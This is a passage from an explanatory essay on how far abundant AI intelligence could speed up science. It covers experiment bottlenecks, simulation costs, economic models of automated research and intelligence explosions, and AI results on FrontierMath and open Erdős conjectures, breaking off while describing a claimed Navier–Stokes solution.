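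The last column of the table also assumes that nobody needs the first result in order to design the second experiment. Amodei noted that scientists often do need it, because many experiments build on earlier ones. If the right experiment at each stage depends on all the previous answers, researchers could still save time by running every possible follow-up at once, provided they can carry it out without the earlier results. But that would take

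1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

experiments instead of ten. This is practical when experiments are cheap. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Nobody could build 1,023 particle accelerators.

Researchers can sometimes replace a slow experiment with a faster one. The worm *C. elegans* lives for only two or three weeks, so biologists can study ageing much faster in worms than in people. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues found that a change in a single gene doubled the worm's lifespan. But a result in worms may not apply to humans. Amodei expected intelligence to lead to more such substitutes over time, such as laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

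### Can AI systems choose good experiments?

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. In one, a force reverses direction from time to time. Others have invisible particles or an extra dimension. The AI chose where to place particles, observed how they moved and tried to work out the law. To pass, it had to predict the paths of new particles accurately and explain the law well enough to satisfy another AI, which graded the answer against notes written by experts.

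The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26 percent of the worlds with one attempt and half with five. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments than when the computer placed the particles at random, but the choice made little difference for the open-source models. This is direct evidence that more capable systems learn more from the same number of experiments.

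GPT-5.5 did better than Claude with up to eight rounds of experiments, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth, while Claude's kept improving up to the maximum of 16. Wiemann and colleagues suspected that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then adjusted its numbers instead of reconsidering it. The systems failed mainly because they experimented too little. One missed a force that changed over time because it had not taken measurements at enough different moments. Better-planned measurements might have revealed the law.

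In *MaD Physics*, Jain, Bennani and colleagues (2026) gave four of Google's Gemini models a fixed measurement budget, and more precise measurements used more of it. The models could observe the simulated systems but not change them, as astronomers do with stars. The researchers found weaknesses in how the models explored and collected data. They also pointed out that several formulas can fit a limited set of measurements equally well, so even a perfect reasoner would need some other reason to prefer one.

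Both groups used simulated worlds, where an experiment takes almost no time and always works. Their results are therefore about choosing and interpreting experiments, and don't show how much faster AI could make a real laboratory.

### Simulation instead of experiment

A reader of Kelly's essay objected that scientists already experiment on detailed computer models of the physical world, which makes experimenting a kind of thinking. *Think Twice* makes a similar argument. Researchers would still have to check a model against reality, but a superintelligence could then run the parts that matched millions of times faster than the real process.

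A simulation calculates what would happen if a hypothesis were true, which supplies the probabilities in Bayes' rule, but someone still has to do an experiment to observe what actually happens. A simulated collider produces whatever particles its programmers included, so it cannot reveal which particles exist.

When scientists already know the relevant laws, a simulation can replace many experiments. Aircraft designers use simulations to reject bad wing designs before they build anything. The question then is how much computation the simulation needs.

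That cost can be enormous in computational physics, the field of the blogger titotal, who has criticized Yudkowsky's story. One property that researchers in the field try to predict is a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The relevant equation has been known since 1926, but nobody can solve it exactly for most materials. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Describing their joint state with just ten grid points in each of three directions requires

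10^(3 × 28) = 10⁸⁴

numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists use approximations instead. One of the simplest takes computing time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, but the band gap it gives for silicon is only about half the measured value. A more accurate method, called GW, takes time that grows with the fourth power in its standard form. If a computer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the simple method and 100 minutes with GW, then 10,000 electrons would take about two years with the simple method and 19,000 years with GW.

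A better idea can reduce computing time considerably. In 2016 Peitao Liu and colleagues published a version of GW whose computing time grows only with the cube of the number of electrons. If it also took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would need 190 years for 10,000 electrons instead of 19,000 years. A superintelligence would probably find more improvements of this kind, but nobody knows how many remain. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argued that some systems have no shortcuts, so neither people nor AI can learn what these systems will do without a comparable amount of computation. His argument relies on a general principle that he has proposed but not proved, so it does not establish which practical problems have shortcuts.

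Even an exact solution would not be enough to predict the behaviour of a particular piece of silicon. Its band gap also depends on its temperature, pressure and any impurities, which someone has to measure.

Research on fusion shows what can go wrong when a simulation leaves out details. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to compress small capsules of hydrogen until the atoms fuse. Simulations had led its physicists to expect ignition, a self-sustaining burn, by 2012, but the experiments fell far short. Small imperfections in the capsules and uneven compression had a greater effect than the simulations predicted. In December 2022, the facility first produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target. A more intelligent researcher might have suspected the simulations sooner, but would still have needed measurements to find out which suspicions were correct.

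### Could three frames reveal general relativity?

Yudkowsky's webcam example can be checked with the same method. Three frames are the fewest from which anyone can calculate the apple's acceleration from its position. If its heights in three successive frames are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the time between frames is t, the acceleration is

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t².

A summary of the story in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* suggests that experts could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Two positions give a speed but no acceleration, although blurring or a bent blade of grass might provide some evidence about forces. Constant acceleration can fit any three heights, so a fourth frame is needed to test whether the acceleration is constant. A mind that knew nothing about the camera would also not know the time between frames or how many centimetres a pixel covered.

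titotal accepted that a superintelligence could work out from two or three frames that the apple is a solid object moving in three dimensions. Newton's theory, in which all masses attract each other, is much harder to infer. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. These explanations predict the same video, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Newton's theory also requires an enormous mass outside the picture, namely the Earth.

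Two apples side by side would not help, because the attraction between them is too weak. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, gravity moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a slight breeze has a far greater effect. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and an apparatus shielded from draughts.

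Telling general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still. At 30 frames per second, an apple falls about 2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. General relativity changes Newton's prediction for such a fall by at most about one part in a billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom. Suppose that the webcam can locate the apple to within 0.1 millimetres, and that its errors are random. If d is the difference between the two predictions and s is the typical error, each video shifts the natural logarithm of the odds towards the correct theory by an average of

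d² / (2s²) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Changing the odds by a factor of 2.7 would take about 50 trillion videos, or about 1.6 million years of filming at one fall per second.

A mind with so little evidence would have to rely on how likely it considered each theory beforehand. Yudkowsky's ideal was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives shorter programs more initial weight, halving the weight with each additional bit of length. If general relativity took 100 more bits to express than Newton's theory, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and the evidence from the apple could not make up the difference. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because that would require solving the halting problem.

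Yudkowsky wrote only that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would have general relativity under consideration. titotal took this to mean that it would assign the theory a fairly high probability, which is a stronger claim. The weaker claim may be true, since a mind that explored enough mathematics could come up with the equations without seeing an apple. But the video would then add almost nothing, and the mind would also be considering countless other theories. titotal illustrated the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer-generated. The software that made them did not include general relativity, so a mind that inferred the theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

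General relativity is a good example of how far thinking can go with little data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it as a case of discovery from scarce data and argues that finding patterns in observations cannot explain the discovery. When Einstein completed the theory in 1915, he had few observations that Newton's theory could not explain. The main one was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had needed telescopes and many decades of records to detect. But Einstein also knew that light always travels at the same speed, and that experiments had found that objects of different materials fall equally fast, to within a few parts in a billion.

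That discrepancy mattered because Einstein had a serious rival. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had published another theory of gravity that was consistent with relativity and in which all objects fall equally fast. No test with falling apples could have ruled it out. But it predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift in the wrong direction and that starlight would not bend as it passed the Sun. Observers of a solar eclipse in 1919 found that starlight does bend.

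In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which experts choose a past breakthrough and remove all later knowledge from the AI's training data. If the AI made the discovery, that would be good evidence that thinking was the main thing missing. It would be weaker evidence about today's open problems, because the experts would have chosen a problem they knew could be solved with the data of the time.

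Training data for such a test is becoming available. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1913, filtered to exclude later text. They tested its understanding of language and its knowledge of historical events, but did not ask it to discover any physics.

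## Economic models of research when intelligence is abundant

Most research projects need data, laboratory time and computing power as well as thinking, and a shortage of any of these can delay even a brilliant scientist. Economists have long studied production that combines several inputs, and some have recently modelled how much faster research would go if intelligence became cheap and plentiful.

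### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Similarly, a project that lacks some other input it needs may gain little from more intelligence.

He imagined an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment remotely and give instructions to people. He rejected the idea that such a system would solve every scientific problem within days, which is close to what Yudkowsky told his mailing list in 1996. He also rejected the opposite view, that data and social obstacles already set the pace and more intelligence would add very little. He expected the truth to vary from task to task, depending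 on five factors:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and people take time to reply. When each experiment builds on the last, a project such as developing a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can shorten.
- Need for data. Particle physics is his main example.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
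- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow many changes. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which work well technically but have had much less impact than they could have had.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expected most of these limits to weaken over time as AI found ways around them, though physical laws would remain absolute. AI might help replace slow experiments with faster ones and improve the way regulators handle clinical trials.

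This is plausible, but Amodei's framework has no numbers, and a way around an obstacle may need the same scarce inputs. An AI that designs a better accelerator still has to wait for people to dig the tunnel. Someone who expects faster change can reply that nobody has shown how long such waits must be. A mathematical model can show how much the remaining slow steps matter, though it can't settle how long they must take.

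### Jones's three quantities

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built such a model around Amodei's question. In it, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress:

- the share of tasks that machines can do,
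- M, the average productivity of machines at those tasks,
- θ (theta), the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how badly a slow task holds back the whole project.

If r₁, r₂ and so on are the outputs of n equally important tasks, progress is proportional to

[(r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ).

With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a very fast task can make up for a slow one. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/r₁, 1/r₂ and so on. Suppose a project has two tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine raises one output to a million. The ordinary average rises from 1 to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to about 2, because the fast task adds almost nothing to the sum of fractions and the slow task determines the result. The further θ falls below zero, the more the result depends on the slowest tasks.

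Computer engineers know the harmonic case as Amdahl's law. Suppose a program spends a third of its running time on calculations that a new chip can do instantly. The other two-thirds takes as long as before, so the program runs 1.5 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from that remaining two-thirds.

### Why infinitely productive machines only double progress

About two-thirds of research and development spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to labour. Jones therefore often assumed that machines account for the remaining third, although much of that money goes to buildings and materials. In his model, if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast with θ = −1.

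This number, 2.25, is the square of the 1.5 in the Amdahl's law example. When θ = −1 and a laboratory divides its budget optimally, each task's share of the spending equals its share of the sum that holds back progress. Removing the machine tasks from that sum makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Because those tasks now cost nothing, the laboratory can also spend its whole budget on people instead of two-thirds of it, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

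If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the microscopes and accelerators that do the other half stay as they are, the tasks that AI cannot speed up account for five-sixths of the spending, so the ceiling falls to (6/5)² = 1.44.

The second factor of 1.5 requires the laboratory to hire 50% more researchers at the same wage. Jones assumed fixed wages, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so for a whole field, where new researchers need years of training. Until they are trained, the ceiling would be closer to 1.5 than to 2.25.

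Even a modest acceleration would matter over time. Jones noted that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

### When AI takes over human tasks

Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Let c be the cost of one unit of output at a task. With θ = −1, a laboratory with budget D makes the fastest progress by spending on each task in proportion to √c. Its progress is then proportional to

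D / (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

Making a machine infinitely productive reduces the cost of its tasks to zero, so they drop out of the sum. Suppose that machines originally account for a share s of the spending and that people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their tasks. The sum shrinks to ρ(1 − s) of its original size, so progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / [ρ(1 − s)]².

With s = 1/3, Jones's two cases follow directly. If AI takes over 25 percent of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the ceiling is 1/(0.75 × 2/3)² = 1/0.5² = 4. If it takes over 90 percent, ρ is 0.1 and the ceiling is 1/(0.1 × 2/3)² = 15² = 225.

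These ceilings assume that every machine, including telescopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. Jones acknowledged that such large multiples would be harder to reach if AI did only some of the machine tasks. The same formula gives an idea of how much harder it would be if half of the machine tasks stayed as they are. That half would still contribute a sixth of the original spending to the sum, whatever else AI took over, and the last column of the table shows the result.

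| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if all machines become infinitely productive | Ceiling if half of the machine tasks stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | 36 times |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With θ = −1, AI must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to do this, however intelligent it is. Above that threshold, the machine productivity required falls sharply as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose machines already did half of all tasks at the start. If AI then takes over 60 percent of human tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive. If it takes over 80 percent, they have to become about 10 times as productive.

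Amodei thought that more and better researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. Under the assumptions in the table's last column, AI would have to take over about 78 percent of human tasks to produce a tenfold acceleration. Amodei's imagined system might do that many, since it would design experiments, analyse results and control robots. But any task it has to ask a technician to do, such as feeding the mice, still counts as a human task.

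The model also bears on the bottleneck claim, that a lack of intelligence limits progress more than a lack of anything else. A small increase in the productivity of the workers or machines at a set of tasks speeds up progress in proportion to those tasks' share of the spending. People account for two-thirds of the spending, so making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by about 0.67 percent, compared with 0.33 percent for machines. If most of what researchers contribute is thinking, the bottleneck claim may well be true today. But as AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks take up less of the budget and further improvements help less, so the claim could become false once intelligence is abundant.

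### How reliable is the model?

The results depend heavily on θ. If bottlenecks are weaker (θ = −0.5), the ceiling of 4 rises to 8 and the ceiling of 225 rises to 3,375. If bottlenecks are stronger (θ = −2), the original ceilings fall to about 2.8 and 58.

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor analyzed millions of scientific papers and patents. They compared citations to a team's work with citations to its members' other work. A team's success was usually close to the harmonic mean of its members' records, so weaker members had more influence than stronger ones. Jones acknowledged that the study varied the people and not the machines, but argued that the same principles apply.

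That is a large step, because a careless co-author can ruin a paper, while a slow laboratory instrument may only delay it. The study also compared people with one another, and their productivity differed by less than a factor of a million. The estimate is reasonable evidence that research has bottlenecks, but weak evidence of exactly how strong they are when one input becomes almost unlimited.

Jones's examples from the history of technology fit the model better. His computer takes a minute to do a calculation for one large statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that much. Telescopes and microscopes are vastly better than human eyes, but they did not make science vastly faster either. These examples support the top rows of the table, where machines excel at a limited range of tasks. Nobody has yet observed a field in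 which machines do 90 percent of what researchers used to do.

The model also uses a fixed list of tasks, though greater intelligence might make some of them unnecessary. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, choosing experiments well cut the number of tests from as many as 999 to ten. If better planning halved the work needed on every remaining task, all the ceilings in the table would double.

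But the list can also grow. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who commented on the paper, examined particle physics, where computers have transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. New instruments often create new work for people, who have to operate them and interpret their data. This makes it hard to say whether the model underestimates or overestimates the effect of AI by keeping the list fixed.

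There are two more reasons for caution about a large acceleration. First, the ceilings apply to the first jump in the rate of progress, and later discoveries may be harder to make, as Bloom and his colleagues found for computer chips. Second, slow progress in one field can limit the gains from progress in another. Curing every cancer would extend life by a limited amount if people still died of heart disease. A tenfold acceleration in a few fields would therefore not make the whole economy grow ten times as fast.

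Jones concluded that the effect of AI will differ greatly between fields. Superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, it could speed up progress only modestly.

### When the product is a better researcher

Jones treated improvements in AI as coming from outside the model. In AI research, however, each discovery can improve the system that makes the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this case, assuming that AI can already do every task in AI software research and that the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. Progress can then come only from better software, such as improved training methods.

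Its simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. The number of researchers keeps growing, but the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster, so progress slows.

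If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months. Yudkowsky used the same kind of sum in 1996, but his did not allow for ideas getting harder to find. Physical limits would eventually stop the process. Forethought is very uncertain how far those limits are above the first AI systems that can do all of the research, but sees no good reason to expect the gap to be small.

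*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point about technology in general, that each improvement can take more work than the last while progress still speeds up in calendar time. Writing, printing and digital networks helped make this possible by letting people share results instead of repeating one another's work.

Forethought describes the balance with one number, r, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling then takes

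2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. With r = 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer. Even then, if the first doubling took a month, software would become about 30 times better within a year.

The research group Epoch had estimated r for several kinds of software. Its central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought adjusted for improvements that these estimates miss, such as new capabilities, and arrived at a range of about 1 to 4.

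But those estimates come from years when researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the hardware. Forethought therefore lowered its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range is consistent with progress either accelerating or slowing down, so the data do not show which would happen.

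### Can better software replace more computers?

Jones's formula gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of computing power could matter. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading AI models. Suppose the other two-thirds buys computing power, θ = −1 and the hardware cannot grow. Replacing every researcher with an infinitely fast mind would then make AI research only 1.5 times as fast, as in the example of Amdahl's law.

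Forethought's main reply is that software progress reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new method halves it, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments, and the ceiling of 1.5 also doubles. AI researchers could also plan experiments better, find errors before a run starts and stop the run as soon as the answer is clear. They might learn a lot from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

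This reply works if small experiments remain informative. If useful discoveries require ever larger experiments, cheaper computation may not let researchers run more of them. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

Another obstacle is that training the largest models takes months, which could hold up every step of the feedback loop. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion, not prevent it, because developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If efficiency improved 30-fold, for example, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time.

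### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback while people are still doing much of the work. They looked for the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if

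(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set the first to 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort therefore has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress at a constant pace.

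The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining the results of many tests into a single score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the score. Unless those 6.5 points also increase research effort by a factor of 2.7, or about 15 percent per point, the next improvement will come more slowly.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best publicly available models gained about 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought even that was too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because research needs more than labour. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

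The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One of the listed estimates puts algorithmic progress at a factor of ten a year instead of three. Changing only that input lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

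An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 17 percent, above the threshold. Two members of the team had already called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. They did not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck was overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

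The acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues considered a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, then by Amdahl's law, perfecting one makes the whole system only twice as efficient. Some processes are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

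### Which assumptions drive the disagreement?

Jones's low ceilings do not directly contradict Forethought's possible explosion, because Jones left many tasks to people while Forethought assumed that AI does everything. The ceiling in Jones's model also disappears if AI takes over every human task and all the machines keep improving. The 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated comes from a period when people still did many of the tasks, so it is poor evidence about what would happen after full automation.

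They disagree more directly about whether intelligence can make up for a shortage of other inputs. Jones treated instruments and other non-AI inputs as separate tasks that AI does not improve. Forethought expected better software to get more out of the available computing power. Cunningham and colleagues left the question open but noted that AI companies could help answer it by giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress.

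AI progress may also be narrow. A system might become much better at improving algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, but gain much less ability in fields where checking is slow. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They also mentioned political obstacles, which fall under Amodei's category of constraints from humans. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

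Amodei expected AI to help create more powerful AI, but thought this would matter less for other sciences than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect. The last row of the table illustrates his point. If AI did all the human work in a field perfectly but half of the machine tasks stayed as they were, progress would be at most 36 times as fast as today. Faster progress would also require AI to improve the instruments and someone to build them.

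## AI systems on problems that need only reasoning

Mathematicians need no accelerators or telescopes, and they can check one another's proofs. If greater intelligence makes hard problems easy anywhere, it should do so in mathematics. AI's progress in mathematics since mid-2025, including on problems that people had failed to solve for decades, is therefore the most direct test of Yudkowsky's claim so far.

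### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, missing only one problem.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. The errors make the early score somewhat unfair, but they can't explain most of the rise. The best system of July 2025 scored 5 percent, or two or three of the 50 problems. Even if it had also deserved credit for all 12 corrected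 problems, it would have solved at most 15 of the remaining 43, or 35 percent.

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI later removed seven problems. Even if all seven came from those 20, 13 would remain. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 whose solutions OpenAI had not seen, unless Epoch AI has shared more of them since.

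The result is good evidence that AI now routinely solves problems that take specialists hours or days. But someone had already solved every problem in the set, so the test can't show how AI would do on problems no one has been able to solve.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

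Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had a limit of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture, with no internet or human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this did not count because it cost $405.

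Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and the total rose to five.

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
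| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problems 74 and 126 fit the first half of Yudkowsky's phrase about problems going from impossible to obvious. Mathematicians had not solved them and neither did the other four models, but Astra solved both on every attempt. Calling them obvious to Astra is harder to justify, because its quickest solution took five hours, 3,600 times the five-second standard suggested earlier.

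Some of that time went into writing the proof in Lean, which can be far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. An AI can therefore fail this test even when it has the right idea. The other four models also tried each conjecture only once, so we can't be sure that any of the 68 was impossible for them.

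### How much does more computation help?

The official run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, at about $10,000 each. All of Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 and produced five. The last three solutions thus cost about $67,000 each, so returns diminished quickly. The comparison is rough because Adamczewski and Bloom varied the budgets and the number of attempts.

Repetition helps when a problem is already within reach. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

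1 − (1 − q)^k.

Astra proved problem 548 in one of three attempts. If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one-third, the chance of at least one success is 70 percent in three independent attempts and 98 percent in ten.

But most of the problems were out of reach. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, and every attempt failed. If the average chance of success per attempt had been higher than about 1.7 percent, the probability of 172 failures in a row would have been below 5 percent. A few of these problems might have been solved after several more attempts, but most of them probably would not have been.

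A newer model apparently made more difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI published them together. This suggests that the quality of thought mattered as well as the amount, though the new model may also have used more computation on some problems.

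### A short proof that people had missed

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. It concerns networks, such as a group of people and the friendships between them. A tree is a connected pattern of links without loops, for example a chain of four people, or one person with three friends. The conjecture says that a group of n people must contain every possible tree of k people (where k is at most n) if the number of friendships is greater than

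(k − 2)n / 2.

In a group of ten, for instance, 11 friendships are enough to guarantee every tree of four people. Mathematicians can easily prove the result for about twice as many friendships as the conjecture requires. They had proved the conjecture itself in many special cases, but not in general.

Adamczewski and Bloom summarized Astra's proof, which counts orderings of the people. Everyone stands in a line in random order. If there are m friendships among n people, the person at the front has 2m/n friends on average. We choose a tree and one of its members as the starting point, then walk down the line. At each friend of the front person, we check whether the people passed so far, including that friend, contain the tree with the front person as its starting point. The main step is to show that, on average, the tree is still incomplete for at most k − 2 of these friends.

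If the group does not contain the tree at all, it is incomplete for every friend. The front person then has at most k − 2 friends on average, which means

2m/n ≤ k − 2, or m ≤ (k − 2)n / 2.

Any group with more friendships than this must therefore contain the tree.

The main step is easy to see when the tree is one person with k − 1 friends. The last of those friends completes it, so it is incomplete for the k − 2 friends who come earlier. We can build other trees from smaller ones. If the result holds for a tree of k − 1 people, we can extend it to the tree made by attaching a new starting person to the old starting point. To do this, we swap the front person with one of their friends, so that the friend is now at the front. The smaller tree, starting from the friend, is still incomplete at the swapped position in at most k − 3 cases on average. In at most one further case, it is completed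 exactly there. In all other cases, the people before that position already contain the smaller tree, and we can attach the original front person to it. That leaves at most k − 2 failures on average. A similar rearrangement joins two trees at a shared starting point.

Adamczewski and Bloom called the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It is a good example of an overlooked idea because it needs no data, equipment or advanced theory that mathematicians lacked in 1962. Unlike the examples of Gödel's speed-up theorem, it also needs no new axiom. Mathematicians could have found it at any time in the next 64 years, but they had not thought about the problem enough, or too few of them had given it enough attention.

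Astra needed 20 hours to find the proof and failed in two of its three attempts, so the proof was hard to find, though it may look obvious in retrospect. For problem 126, Astra found three distinct proofs, all reasonably short, so people had missed several routes to the answer. Thomas Bloom considered the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expected mathematicians to need some time to understand it.

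### The Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the speed of a smooth flow that obeys the equations could grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a flow in which this happens. A smooth force sets a fluid in motion from rest and creates a vortex, which shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

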